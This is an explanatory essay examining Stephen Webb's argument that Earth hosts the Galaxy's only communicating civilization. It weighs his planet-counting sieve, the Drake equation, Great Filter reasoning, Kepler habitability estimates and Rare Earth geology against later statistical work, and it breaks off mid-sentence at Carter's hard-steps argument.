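# Stephen Webb's "we are alone" answer to the Fermi paradox

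## Fermi's question and why Webb rejects most answers

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the expectation that the Galaxy holds many civilizations and the absence of any sign of them. The physicist Stephen Webb has collected explanations for it since the 1980s. The 2002 edition of his book *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens... Where Is Everybody?* covers 50 of them, and the 2015 edition covers 75. Both editions end with his own explanation, that there is nobody to hear from. He thinks a planet must pass many filters (conditions or steps that only a fraction of planets pass) before it produces a communicating civilization, meaning a species with the technology to send signals or craft between stars. In his view, Earth is probably the only planet in the Galaxy that has produced one.

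### A question over lunch

In the summer of 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi walked to lunch with three colleagues at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. Newspapers were full of flying saucer reports, and the group joked about a *New Yorker* cartoon that blamed aliens for the disappearance of the city's trash cans. The talk had moved on to other things when Fermi asked, "Where is everybody?" His companions took him to mean visitors from other stars. One of them, Herbert York, later recalled that Fermi made some quick estimates and concluded that such visitors should have come long ago and many times over. Fermi published nothing about it, and the story rests on what the others told Eric Jones, a Los Alamos scientist, more than thirty years later.

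His reasoning is easy to reconstruct. The Galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a craft moving at 1% of the speed of light would need 10 million years to cross it. That is less than a thousandth of the Galaxy's age, which is more than 10 billion years. A civilization that started a billion years before ours could have made the trip a hundred times. Such a speed is far beyond present engineering. Voyager 1 is leaving the Sun at about 17 kilometres a second, and at that rate it would need some 73,000 years to travel the distance to the nearest star. But no law of physics rules out travel at 1% of light speed, which would shorten that trip to a little over 400 years.

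How many civilizations might have set out? The radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote down the usual way of estimating this for a meeting in 1961:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

- N is the number of communicating civilizations in the Galaxy now.
- R is the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year.
- f_p is the fraction of stars that have planets.
- n_e is the number of planets suitable for life around each star that has planets.
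- f_l is the fraction of those planets on which life starts.
- f_i is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves.
- f_c is the fraction of intelligent species that become able and willing to communicate between stars.
- L is the number of years for which such a species goes on communicating.

The calculation works like a population count, in which births per year times average lifespan gives the number alive at any moment. Webb imagines an optimistic Fermi choosing one new star a year, planets around half of all stars, two suitable planets in each system, life and intelligence certain to develop on those planets, one intelligent species in ten that communicates, and a million years of communication. These values multiply to 100,000 civilizations. (Webb mistakenly prints a million.) If life starts on only one suitable planet in a thousand and civilizations communicate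 for only a thousand years, N falls to 0.1, and the Galaxy has no communicating civilizations most of the time.

Astronomers have good values for R (a few stars form each year) and f_p (nearly all stars have planets). The values from f_l onwards are guesses. Webb conceded in 2024, on The Jim Rutt Show's *Stephen Webb on Where Are the Aliens?*, that anyone can make the paradox go away by choosing small enough values for these terms. The paradox is a problem only for people who expect N to be large.

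Life appeared on Earth soon after conditions allowed, but this is much weaker evidence that life starts easily (a high f_l) than it first appears. Webb argues that observers may need an early start. If evolution usually takes four billion years to get from the first cell to an astronomer, and a planet like ours stays habitable for six billion, then astronomers can arise only where life began in the first two billion years. All of them will find that life began early on their planet, even if it began on only one planet in a trillion. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves where observers were able to arise. The early start is still some evidence that life starts easily, since life on Earth seems to have begun well inside the two-billion-year window.

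### The answers Webb turns down

Webb sorts the 74 solutions other than his own into three groups: ten in which aliens are or have been here, forty in which they exist but we have yet to see or hear from them, and twenty-four in which they do not exist.

The ten include UFOs, for which he finds the evidence poor, an old Los Alamos joke that the aliens live among us and call themselves Hungarians, and the zoo scenario, in which advanced species watch the Earth and stay out of sight. Webb objects that no test could count against the zoo scenario. If we look for the watchers and find nobody, its defenders can reply that the watchers are good at hiding.

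The forty answers are probably the most popular with working scientists. Some concern physical obstacles, such as the distance between stars, and some concern technique, such as listening on the wrong frequency. In many others, which Webb calls sociological, the aliens could travel or call but don't, perhaps because they are afraid, have lost interest in expansion, or think us beneath their notice. Any of these reasons might be true of some civilizations, but to explain the silence it has to be true of every one.

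One proposed answer is that civilizations stay at home in virtual worlds. A species completes its science, or believes it has, and stops exploring because its computers can supply any experience it wants, while a real voyage to another star is slow, expensive and dull. Webb calls this an "uncomfortably plausible" future for humankind and guesses that many of us would choose it, but he rejects it as a solution to the paradox. A taste for simulation might be a human failing that other species lack. Even a species with nothing left to learn about physics could learn the art and history of another civilization only by contacting it, and the explanation fails if even one species wants to do so.

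This objection nearly rules out the explanation if the Galaxy has many civilizations, but only slightly weakens it if there are few. If each civilization independently has a 99% chance of retiring into virtual worlds, the chance that all of 1,000 civilizations do so is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 4 in 100,000. For ten civilizations, the chance is 90%. Webb gave a partial answer to the case of few civilizations on The Jim Rutt Show, where he pointed out that in a civilization that could use the energy of a whole star, small groups or even individuals could make themselves detectable across space. The explanation would then have to cover every faction in every civilization, and even ten civilizations could contain a very large number of factions.

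Webb's case against explanations based on motive also assumes that civilizations act independently. If advanced technology leads all of them into the same trap, a thousand civilizations could fall silent without happening to share a preference for silence. Physical obstacles are harder for him to dismiss than motives because physics is the same for everyone. He answers that other civilizations could be millions or billions of years older than ours, and he doubts that in all that time none would learn to cross the distance between stars, or at least to send a signal across it. "They don't exist" is the group of answers that remains, because the claims of visitors are unsupported, the explanations from motive require too much uniformity, and the physical obstacles seem surmountable.

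Others had reasoned this way before Webb. In 1975 Michael Hart started from the fact that no beings from outer space are on Earth now, and listed four possible explanations: space travel is unfeasible, the aliens chose not to come, they have not had time, or they came but we do not see them today. Hart argued that all four fail and that ours is the first civilization in the Galaxy. In his 1980 paper "Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist", the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the case by considering self-replicating probes, machines that land in a planetary system, build copies of themselves from local rock and send the copies on. He estimated that probes travelling at a fortieth of the speed of light would spread through the whole Galaxy in about 4 million years.

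### How much the silence can bear

Robert Freitas thought it was a glaring mistake to infer that aliens don't exist from the fact that we haven't seen them. In 1984 he pointed out that the same reasoning would rule out lemmings. They have about three litters a year of up to eight young, so within a few years they should outweigh everything else alive, yet most of us have never seen one. Similarly, if aliens exist they should be here, and if they are here we should see them, but neither step is certain. A small probe parked in the asteroid belt would almost certainly escape our notice.

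Webb, who read this as a new graduate, sided with Freitas at first. Stephen Gillett, whose article had provoked the attack, later found a good reply. Competition from other species keeps lemmings from covering the Earth, so anyone who sees no lemmings still sees a planet full of life, whereas astronomers who look into space see no sign of life at all.

Drake made the first radio search in 1960 and pointed his telescope at two stars. Receivers and computers have improved enormously since, but a telescope still has to face the right way, on the right frequency, at the right moment. Webb puts the directions in the millions and the frequencies in the billions, which makes at least a thousand trillion combinations without counting possible arrival times. Even a dish 305 metres across, the size of the one at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, would struggle to pick up our own broadcasts from much beyond the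 orbit of Pluto. A civilization like ours around the nearest star could therefore have escaped every search so far, so the failure to detect a signal is almost no evidence against civilizations that broadcast as weakly as we do.

The lack of detections is better evidence against conspicuous civilizations than against quiet ones. A civilization that surrounded its star with light collectors (a Dyson sphere, or swarm) would have to release the energy as heat, which would be visible in the infrared. In 2009 Richard Carrigan examined more than 250,000 objects from an infrared satellite survey and found only a few that might conceivably be Dyson spheres. Radio observations of the 16 least unlikely candidates found nothing of interest. This is still a small sample, fewer than one object for every million of the Galaxy's perhaps 400 billion stars. Breakthrough Listen, a large radio search, has looked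 farther away, checking whole galaxies for very powerful transmitters. Webb took its results to mean that civilizations using the full power of a star are very rare in our neighbourhood, if there are any.

The silence of the sky is therefore evidence mainly against civilizations that spread or broadcast. Nobody seems to have settled the Earth, but a selection effect also limits what we can infer from that. A new intelligent species could hardly evolve on a planet that colonists had already taken over, so any species that asks Fermi's question will probably find its home planet unoccupied, however much of the rest of the Galaxy is settled.

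Settlement might also be slow, or leave gaps. William Newman and Carl Sagan modelled it as diffusion, like heat spreading along a rod. They found that if civilizations keep their populations steady, the nearest would need about 13 billion years to reach us. Geoffrey Landis assumed that distance limits each colony to about five suitable stars, and that each has a one-in-three chance of sending out colonies of its own. Where a colony loses interest in settling further, expansion in that direction stops. With these values, the Galaxy ends up with large settled regions and equally large empty ones, and the Earth could lie in an empty one.

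Webb admires the Landis model because it lets civilizations differ, but he finds it unconvincing. The gaps it predicts would fill up if colonies sometimes died, letting others pass through the space they left, and if settled cultures sometimes regained the urge to travel. A gap also wouldn't explain why we hear nothing, since the colonies around us would presumably want to talk to one another, and radio takes far fewer resources than travel.

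Webb returns to self-replicating probes to answer the argument that settlement would be slow. In 2024 he cited a calculation by two Oxford researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which a civilization dismantles Mercury and builds a Dyson swarm from the material. Six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch probes to the whole Galaxy and to other galaxies. If every probe builds two more, 39 rounds of doubling give more probes than the Galaxy has stars, so manufacturing adds little to the travel time. In the book, Webb adds that if such civilizations had arisen a billion years ago and sent out probes at 80% of the speed of light, visitors from over a million galaxies could have reached us by now.

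All this concerns what physics permits, and Webb said he was not calling such an expansion likely, or even desirable. Nobody has built a self-replicating probe. If there is some reason why nobody can, it applies to every civilization, so this explanation avoids the problem with the sociological answers, which need every civilization to behave alike. If the probes do work, a single civilization with the ambition is enough to fill the Galaxy. It is hard to believe that none of 100,000 civilizations had that ambition, but easy to believe that none of five did. The absence of probes is therefore evidence against many old and capable civilizations in the Galaxy, though a few quiet ones remain possible.

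### What Webb claims

Webb goes further and concludes that there are no other communicating civilizations, a narrower claim than "we are alone" suggests. He is willing to grant that life has started on many planets, and a Galaxy full of bacteria would be compatible with his claim. He is less clear about how far the claim extends. In the book he calls ours the only technologically advanced civilization in the Galaxy, "and perhaps the whole universe", and towards the end he wonders what it would mean to be the only conscious species anywhere. Limiting the claim to the Galaxy is the safer reading, because the Drake equation and most of the settlement models cover nothing larger.

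Webb does not claim to have solved the paradox. Asked on The Jim Rutt Show which answer he would bet on, he said that we are alone, and added that part of him would like to lose the bet. He also calls the idea "by no means an original suggestion". Hart and Tipler argued for it before him, and the related Rare Earth hypothesis holds that microbes may be common in the universe but complex life is rare. The lack of evidence for other civilizations does not show that there is only one rather than a few, so Webb has tried two further arguments, one from a count of suitable planets in 2002 and one from the other species on Earth in 2015.

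## Webb's two arguments that we are alone

In 2002 Webb argued that we are alone by counting planets. He started with all the planets in the Galaxy, applied one requirement after another, removed the planets that failed each, and ended with only ours. In 2015 he replaced the count with an argument about what people are really looking for when they search for other civilizations. Neither argument relies on new observations.

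### The sieve of 2002

Webb modelled the count on the sieve of Eratosthenes, an ancient Greek method for finding prime numbers. To find the primes up to 120, you list the whole numbers from 2 to 120 and cross out every multiple of 2 except 2 itself, then every multiple of 3 except 3, and do the same with 5 and 7. The 30 numbers left are the primes. No single pass removes all the non-primes, and some numbers are crossed out more than once (6 is a multiple of both 2 and 3). Steve Johnston, in Softwarephysics' *A Further Comment on Fermi's Paradox and the Galactic Scarcity of Software* (2015), calls this "overkill" and says Webb thought something similar may have happened to the Galaxy's planets. Many separate requirements, none of them decisive, might together remove all but one.

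The figures below come from *Where is Everybody?*, Anthony Williams's 2009 review of Webb's book. The starting total assumes 100 billion stars with ten planets each. The galactic habitable zone is the part of the Galaxy thought to have enough heavy elements and few enough dangers for complex life. A continuously habitable planet is one that can keep liquid water on its surface for billions of years.

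| Filter | Share that passes | Planets left |
|---|---|---|
| All planets in the Galaxy | | 1 trillion |
| In the galactic habitable zone | 20% | 200 billion |
| Around a Sun-like star | 5% | 10 billion |
| Continuously habitable | 0.1% | 10 million |
| Life starts | 5% | 500,000 |
| Life escapes catastrophe | 80% | 400,000 |
| Complex life evolves | 1 in 40 | 10,000 |
| Tools, high intelligence and complex language | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |

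The last row brings the count down to one, and it is the least supported row. Williams reports no separate figures for tools, intelligence and language, only Webb's belief that they leave one planet. If the three steps are equally hard, about one planet in 22 passes each one. One in ten is also a reasonable guess, and it would leave ten civilizations.

Even if every figure is right, a final count of one is a weaker case for being alone than it seems. Neither Webb nor Williams does the following calculation. The last row gives each of 10,000 planets a one in 10,000 chance of passing. Earth passed, so the expected number of civilizations on the other 9,999 planets, m, is about 1. If the planets are independent, the chance that all of the others fail is about e^−m, which is 37% when m = 1. Webb's figures therefore make it more likely than not that at least one other civilization exists.

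To be 95% confident that we are alone, we would need m = 0.05, which requires filters 20 times stricter than those in the table. But the table's filters could just as well be 20 times too strict. If life starts on every habitable planet instead of one in 20, m rises to 20, and the chance that we are alone falls to about two in a billion.

Multiplying the shares can also give the wrong answer if the filters aren't independent. Two filters that each pass 10% of planets leave 1% if they are independent, but 10% if they reject the same planets. The number sieve doesn't show this problem, because removing multiples of 3 leaves two-thirds of the numbers whether or not the multiples of 2 have already been removed. The filters for planets may not be independent. For example, a quiet neighbourhood in the Galaxy should help a planet through both the first filter in the table and the one for catastrophes.

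Estimating each share only among planets that have passed all the earlier filters avoids this mistake. Webb's later figures have this form, since he asks how many of the ten million habitable planets have life, and then how many of those keep it. Overlap is a bigger problem for anyone who takes each share from a different field of research and multiplies them.

### Many filters or one

The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever makes the whole path from dead matter to a visible, expanding civilization so improbable the "Great Filter". It could be one large barrier or a series of smaller ones. Eight barriers that each let through one planet in ten have the same effect as a single barrier that lets through one in 100 million, and the lack of any sign of other civilizations is equally good evidence for both.

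The difference matters once we learn more about a particular step. If biologists find that one of the eight moderate steps is easy, the expected number of civilizations rises tenfold, and a strong case for being alone could still hold. If the improbability lies in a single barrier and that barrier turns out to be easy, the expected number rises 100 million times and the case fails.

Webb prefers an explanation with many filters, and said on The Jim Rutt Show that their combined effect matters to him, rather than any one filter. His 2002 count is less evenly spread across the filters than this suggests. Going from a trillion planets to one takes twelve factors of ten, and two rows of the table, continuous habitability and the last row, account for seven of the twelve.

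The Great Filter could also lie ahead of us, if civilizations tend to destroy themselves. Webb's table has no row for this because it counts the planets on which a civilization ever arises, not how long each civilization lasts. Williams illustrates why lifespan matters by supposing that one star in a million has produced a civilization over the past two billion years, or 100,000 in all, and that each lasted 1,000 years. Their lifespans would add up to 100 million years, which is 5% of the period. The expected number of civilizations at any one moment would therefore be 0.05, giving us a 95% chance of having no contemporaries.

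This works only if almost all civilizations are short-lived. A single civilization that lasted 100 million years would double Williams's total, and even a short-lived one could leave behind self-replicating probes that kept spreading.

### Ranges in place of single guesses

If a figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 20, a calculation that uses it should include the whole range of plausible values. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, showed how much difference this makes. They begin with a toy example in which the chance that a star has a civilization is the product of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion per star. In a Galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means an average of 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding none is about 4 in 10^44.

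But nobody in the example knows that the factors are 0.1. When Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, the Galaxy came out empty 21% of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny. A minority of the simulated galaxies were very crowded, which kept the average at 100 civilizations even though an empty Galaxy was quite likely.

They then did the same with the Drake equation, in two ways. First they collected dozens of published estimates and recombined them at random, taking the star formation rate from one author, the fraction of planets with life from another, and so on. This gave a 30% chance that N, the expected number of civilizations in the Galaxy, is below one. They treat this as the chance that we are alone, since the two differ by only about a percentage point. Next they used their own judgement of what scientists know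 about each factor, which gave a 52% chance, even though the average value of N was 27 million.

Finally, they took the silence into account. Finding nothing around 1,000 stars raises the 52% to only 53%. The absence of any settlement in our part of the Galaxy raises it to 99.6%, but only if we assume that civilizations spread and that their settlements last.

These results support Webb's conclusion better than they support his reasons. Webb is willing to grant that life is common, but nearly all the pessimism in the second calculation comes from f_l, the fraction of suitable planets on which life starts. Sandberg and colleagues think the rate at which life starts is hugely uncertain, and they model it with a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, with a standard deviation of 50 powers.

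Their ranges also show what happens if he is right about that, although the following figures are not theirs. With life on every suitable planet, the median value of N is about 3,000, and the chance that N is below one falls from 52% to about 10%, or to about 23% with life on 5% of them, as in Webb's count. For the Galaxy to be probably empty, the later steps must then be much harder than Sandberg and colleagues assume. They are in Webb's count, where only one in 400,000 of the planets that keep their life produces a civilization. The lowest values in Sandberg and colleagues' ranges for intelligence and communication multiply to one in 100,000.

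Correlated factors could also affect this calculation. Sandberg and colleagues tested two cases, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts that sterilize many planets at once, and found a modest effect.

### Crowded or nearly empty

The astronomers Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, tried to avoid guessing the separate factors. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.) They start from a thought experiment by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which someone has a jar of an unknown chemical and a long row of beakers of water. Before trying it, we should expect the chemical to dissolve in nearly all the beakers or in almost none. It would dissolve in half of them only if the small differences in temperature and pressure along the bench happened to span the point where the outcome changes. Kipping and Lewis think we should likewise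 expect life or technology to appear on nearly all similar planets or on almost none.

To turn this into mathematics they divide space into "seats", which could be planets or star systems. Civilizations appear in empty seats at one rate and disappear from occupied seats at another. The population is steady when appearances and disappearances balance, and the fraction of seats occupied is then

F = λ / (1 + λ)

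where λ is the birth rate divided by the death rate. If λ is 15, 94% of seats are occupied. If it is one in a thousand, about 0.1% are. A graph of F against λ, with λ marked in powers of ten, is a stretched S: almost flat near zero, a steep climb around λ = 1, then almost flat near full occupation. If every power of ten is equally likely for λ, most of the probability lies on the two flat parts.

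Kipping and Lewis reject the crowded end because we see no sign of technology elsewhere, and because for most of its history Earth had no multicellular life, let alone a civilization. A search of 1,000 to 10,000 stars can then succeed only if λ lies on a fairly short stretch of the curve, well above one in 10,000 but not much above one. Since λ could be extremely small, they think it would be a coincidence if it fell there.

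They allow some exceptions. The population might still be growing, but a wave of settlement would fill the Galaxy in less than about a billion years, so we would have to be living during that interval. Or settlers might already fill much of the universe but not have reached the region where we arose. In that case we should look for signs of them in distant galaxies.

A "nearly empty" Galaxy could still contain other civilizations, which would make Webb wrong. Kipping and Lewis point out that if λ is one in ten billion, a search of 100 billion stars should find ten civilizations. We are probably alone only if λ is below about one in 100 billion, and how likely that is depends on how low λ could be. If λ could be anywhere from 10^−30 to 1, 19 of the 30 powers of ten are low enough. If the range stops at 10^−15, only 4 of the 15 are. Kipping and Lewis say that nobody knows of any lower limit,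 so we can't use the argument to determine whether we are alone.

The beaker analogy has its own problem, because planets vary far more than Jaynes's beakers, which all hold the same water. A reader who commented on Centauri Dreams' *The Odds on an Empty Cosmos* (2024), an article about the paper, objected that the answer depends on how we describe the planets. The share of "Earth-like" planets with life will range from nearly all to hardly any, depending on how narrowly we define the term.

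*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) concludes that Kipping and Lewis's reasoning does not carry over directly to "infections" that could fill the universe and leave it without observers, because in their model a full universe is full of observers. This does not affect the original argument about civilizations.

Kipping and Lewis's result is consistent with a Great Filter at any point on the path, so it gives no special support to Webb's list of filters. Their pessimism, like Webb's, does not extend to life in general.

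### The argument of 2015

Webb was unhappy with how he had argued in the first edition, so in the second he argued for the same conclusion differently. He begins with the reasons his friends give for believing in aliens. Those who aren't scientists tend to say that space is too big for us to be the only ones. Webb replies that most of the universe is dark matter and dark energy, which as far as we know can't form living things, and that most of the rest is spread too thinly. We therefore can't infer much from size alone about how many places could support life.

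His friends in the physical sciences point to the number of planets instead. One estimate, which Webb thinks may be optimistic, gives the Galaxy 100 billion habitable, Earth-like planets. If each of the universe's roughly 500 billion galaxies has that many, the total is 50 sextillion (5 × 10^22). His friends think that surely at least one of those other planets has produced someone to talk to.

Webb answers that we can't call a number large until we know what to compare it with. His example is Graham's number, which the mathematician Ronald Graham used as an upper limit for the answer to a problem about committees. Ordinary notation is useless for writing it, so Webb uses arrows. One arrow means a power, so 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Two arrows make a tower of powers, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, about 7.6 trillion. Three arrows make a tower of 3s that is 7.6 trillion levels high. Graham's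 number takes 64 steps to reach. The first step is 3↑↑↑↑3, and the result of each step is the number of arrows in the next. If the chance of a planet producing intelligent life were one in Graham's number, 50 sextillion planets would make no difference.

This comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks the number of planets settles the question, but it isn't evidence that we are alone. It shows that the odds could be tiny without giving any reason to think they are, and it would work against any number of planets astronomers could ever count. Webb also doesn't need odds nearly that long. If the chance were one in 10^30 per planet, the expected number of other civilizations on all 50 sextillion planets would be one in 20 million.

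The positive part of the argument is a list of requirements for the kind of life we are looking for. Life may start on many planets, but it must then survive for billions of years and become complex. It must produce creatures with senses similar to ours, high intelligence and self-awareness, which also have the materials and the need to make tools. They must have a language we could understand, live in social groups, and develop science and mathematics. By the end of the list, Webb writes, "We're searching for ourselves". He finds it somewhat arrogant to expect evolution elsewhere to produce the qualities that define humans, when millions of species on Earth do well without them.

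Several of these requirements matter only if we want a conversation. A species that found its way by smell and had a language no human could learn might still build a Dyson sphere that we could detect, and its probes could still reach the solar system. We need to explain the absence of probes and visible engineering as well as the absence of messages, so shared senses and an intelligible language should come off the list. There is a better case for keeping toolmaking, science and large-scale cooperation.

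The list also describes only one route to a communicating civilization, the human one. Each detail we add makes it less likely that another planet matches the list, but it lowers the chance of finding a communicating civilization only if such a civilization requires that detail. An octopus-like species might develop technology through a different series of steps that would look just as unlikely when written out in full. To find the chance that any civilization arises, we would have to add up the chances of all such routes, which is why Kipping and Lewis use a single birth rate that covers all of them. On The Jim Rutt Show, Webb accepted that there may be many different routes.

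The 2015 argument is harder to test than the count because it contains no fractions to check and depends on the judgement that technology requires a great many human peculiarities.

### Barriers in the TED talk

The numbers returned in Webb's 2018 TED talk *Where are all the aliens?* He said that people who think about the question usually name four barriers between a planet and a communicating civilization:

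- Habitability: the planet needs liquid water.
- Abiogenesis: life has to start from non-living matter.
- Technological civilization: some form of life has to develop advanced technology.
- Communication across space: the civilization has to make itself known, and go on doing so for long enough.

In Webb's experience, people who put numbers on these four usually end up with thousands of civilizations in the Galaxy, and so with a paradox. Purely as an illustration, he added four more barriers to make eight: a habitable planet, a stable climate, the start of life, complex life, sophisticated tools, science and mathematics, social creatures with complex grammar, and the avoidance of disaster. He supposed that one planet in a thousand gets past each. Out of a trillion planets, one would remain after the fourth barrier, and after the eighth there would be one civilization in a trillion galaxies.

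Webb acknowledged that the real chances of passing each barrier could be higher or lower than the one he picked, and the result depends almost entirely on that choice. If one planet in ten passes each barrier, the same eight barriers leave 10,000 civilizations in our Galaxy. If about one in 32 passes, they leave one.

Webb ended hopefully, telling the audience that "All barriers are behind us". But the last barrier on his list includes disasters that civilizations bring on themselves. Ours could still cause one, so the claim is hard to reconcile with his list.

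## Evidence from planets and from life, and the comparison with Rare Earth

Both of Webb's arguments depend on how many planets could support life, and on how often that life becomes complex and intelligent. Astronomers can now estimate the number of planets, but the only evidence about life itself comes from Earth.

### Three views of what is rare

The Rare Earth hypothesis, which the palaeontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee put forward in *Rare Earth* (2000), is that animals, unlike microbes, need so many favourable conditions that few planets have them all. In *Lucky Planet* (2014), the geophysicist David Waltham concentrated on one of these conditions, climate. The Earth's climate has stayed mild enough for life for about four billion years, and Waltham thinks this was largely luck. Webb accepts filters of this kind and adds others that come after animals: high intelligence,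 tools, language and science.

Finding microbes on another planet would be consistent with all of these views, but it would weaken the case that we are alone, because most of the pessimism in Sandberg and colleagues' calculation came from doubt about whether life starts at all. Finding animals on a nearby planet would count strongly against Ward and Brownlee's view and Waltham's, since we would be unlikely to find any so close if few planets had them. Webb could reply that animal life rarely leads to a technological species. A signal from elsewhere in the Galaxy would prove Webb wrong, but it would do less damage to the Rare Earth hypothesis, because complex life on two planets out of billions would still be rare.

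### How many planets are habitable

The habitable zone is the range of distances from a star at which a planet can have liquid water on its surface. Between 2009 and 2013 the Kepler space telescope monitored more than 150,000 stars for the slight dimming caused by a planet passing in front of its star. In 2020 Steve Bryson and colleagues used Kepler's data to estimate how many rocky planets orbit in the habitable zones of stars roughly like the Sun. Centauri Dreams gives their total for the Galaxy as 300 million.

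Webb's 2002 count had 10 million habitable planets at the equivalent stage. If we replace his figure with the Kepler one and keep his later filters, we get 30 civilizations instead of one. With 30 others expected, the chance that we are alone would be about one in ten trillion.

The two figures measure different things, however. Bryson and colleagues counted planets that are in the habitable zone now and have between 0.5 and 1.5 times the Earth's radius. Mars would count under that definition, because it is just large enough and lies inside the zone, although its average temperature is about −55 °C. Webb's 10 million planets must remain continuously habitable as their stars brighten and the habitable zone moves outwards, and they must also lie in the galactic habitable zone. If one in 30 of the Kepler planets meets these stricter conditions, his count would stay the same, but nobody has measured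 that fraction.

The Kepler total could also be too low. *Are We There Yet?* (Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) gives the Kepler team's final result as 0.37 to 0.60 planets per Sun-like star, using a cautious definition of the habitable zone. Webb counts 5 billion Sun-like stars, so the total would be about two to three billion planets.

Other groups disagree with the Kepler team. *Modelling the Milky Way's exoplanet population based on cosmological galaxy simulations* (2025) cites estimates for Sun-like stars that range from under 1% to at least 50%. *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (2025), by Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues, attributes much of the disagreement to the telescope's limits. (η⊕, or "eta-Earth", is the number of potentially habitable planets per star.) The Kepler team counted a planet only if it was seen passing in front of its star three times. The telescope watched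 the same stars for only 1,420 days before it lost the ability to point steadily, so it could not detect planets with orbits longer than 710 days. Most Sun-like stars also turned out to vary more in brightness than the Sun, and temperature changes in the telescope produced false alarms that recurred about every 372 days, close to an Earth year.

Astronomers fill the gap by extrapolating from planets that are larger or closer to their stars. *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* (2026), which corrects for companion stars that Kepler could not see separately, still starts from planets with orbits under 100 days, whereas orbits in the habitable zone of a Sun-like star last at least about 240 days. Estimates also depend on the minimum radius chosen. In one study that Fernandes and colleagues mention, lowering it from 0.75 to 0.5 of the Earth's more than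 doubled the estimate. Bryson and colleagues decline to give a best value.

The figure of 300 million leaves out planets of red dwarfs, the small, cool stars that make up most of the Galaxy. A planet must orbit a red dwarf closely to stay warm, and at that distance the star's gravity usually slows the planet's rotation until one side always faces the star. Flares may also strip away the planet's air. Moore (2023), in *The "Habitability" of Worlds (Part II)*, argues that such planets may be habitable, since air and oceans carry heat around a planet better than scientists used to think. Bryson and colleagues treat the question as open. If Moore is right, Webb was too strict when he removed 95% of planets for not orbiting a Sun-like star.

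### Plate tectonics, climate and the Moon

Ward and Brownlee consider plate tectonics essential for animals on any planet, as *Geo-engineering Gone Awry* notes. The main reason is that plate movement helps control the Earth's temperature. Rain washes carbon dioxide out of the air, and the resulting weak acid dissolves rock. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where they settle as carbonate. The moving plates drag the carbonate into the hot interior, and volcanoes return the carbon dioxide to the air. When the planet warms, rock dissolves faster, which removes more carbon dioxide and cools the planet again. When it cools, rock dissolves more slowly while volcanoes keep releasing carbon dioxide, which warms the planet again.

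Earth is the only planet known to have plate tectonics, but nobody understands the process well enough to predict how common it is. Webb guesses it is uncommon but not very rare, and suspects other planets could regulate their temperature without it. Some scientists think the collision that formed the Moon also set the plates moving. If so, large moons and plate tectonics tend to occur together and are not independent filters.

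The carbon cycle also matters for Waltham's claim about luck. When life began, the Sun gave off only about 70% as much heat as it does now. The young Earth didn't freeze because its air held more greenhouse gas, and it didn't overheat later because the gas declined as the Sun brightened. Waltham thinks these trends may have cancelled by coincidence. Because of the observation selection effect, we can't infer from the Earth's good record how often planets are so fortunate. In the chemist James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, living things keep the balance instead. The weathering of rock is another explanation, which requires less luck than Waltham's and less help from life than Lovelock's. The more reliable this feedback is, the weaker Waltham's filter becomes. According to Moore, the feedback is stronger, and works over a wider range of sunlight, than scientists believed in the 1960s.

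Waltham's better evidence for luck is the Moon, because life can't have influenced its size. The Moon is unusually large for its planet, with 1/81 of the Earth's mass, and it helps keep the tilt of the Earth's axis within about 1.5 degrees of its average. Mars has only two tiny moons, and its tilt swings between 15 and 35 degrees and may have ranged from 0 to 60 over the past ten million years. This contrast might suggest that complex life needs a large moon to keep the seasons steady.

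Waltham's computer model shows that a large moon, despite its benefits, can eventually make the tilt of a planet's axis unstable. The Earth's axis traces a circle once every 26,000 years, like the axis of a spinning top. Tides slow the Earth's rotation and push the Moon away by about 4 centimetres a year, and both changes slow the circling. In about 1.5 billion years, one circle will take 50,000 years. The orbits of the planets oscillate with about the same period, so their small pulls will then build up and the tilt will start to vary chaotically. A larger moon would make this happen sooner. If the Moon's radius were 10 kilometres larger (about 0.6%) and the young Earth's day had been 10 minutes longer, the instability would be starting about now.

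Waltham finds it suspicious that the Moon is almost as large as it could be without having caused trouble already. He suspects that large moons help complex life in some other way, perhaps by making ice ages milder and less frequent, but this is speculation based on a single moon. It isn't clear that animals need a steady tilt, since Moore says that scientists now consider strongly tilted planets potentially habitable. Imagining that our Moon disappears can't tell us whether a large moon is necessary, because an Earth that had never had a moon would have kept a shorter day, and its axis would behave differently.

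### Complex cells and hard steps

For about two billion years, all life on Earth consisted of bacteria and archaea, two kinds of small cell without a nucleus. Animals, plants and fungi are made of eukaryotic cells, which are thousands of times larger and keep their DNA in a nucleus. Most of their energy comes from mitochondria, small bodies inside the cell that have their own DNA. This DNA resembles bacterial DNA, and biologists infer that mitochondria descend from a bacterium that came to live inside another cell, probably an archaeon.

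This merger seems to have succeeded only once. All known eukaryotes share one ancestor, and biologists have found no cells partway between bacteria and eukaryotes. The biochemists Nick Lane and William Martin explained why bacteria might be unable to make the change gradually. A bacterium generates energy across its outer membrane and needs copies of its genes nearby to control the voltage. If it grew to the size of a eukaryotic cell, it would have tens of thousands of times less energy per gene. Mitochondria solve the problem by spreading many small membranes, with the genes to control them, through the inside of the cell. If this is the only way around the limit, complex life could not evolve until this unlikely partnership formed.

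The physicist Brandon Carter had argued in 1983 that the date of our arrival is itself evidence of improbable steps. Humans appeared when the Earth was nearly 5 billion years old, about halfway through the Sun's life of 10 billion years. Evolution has no obvious connection with the rate at which stars burn, so Carter considered how long it might take, on average, to produce observers:

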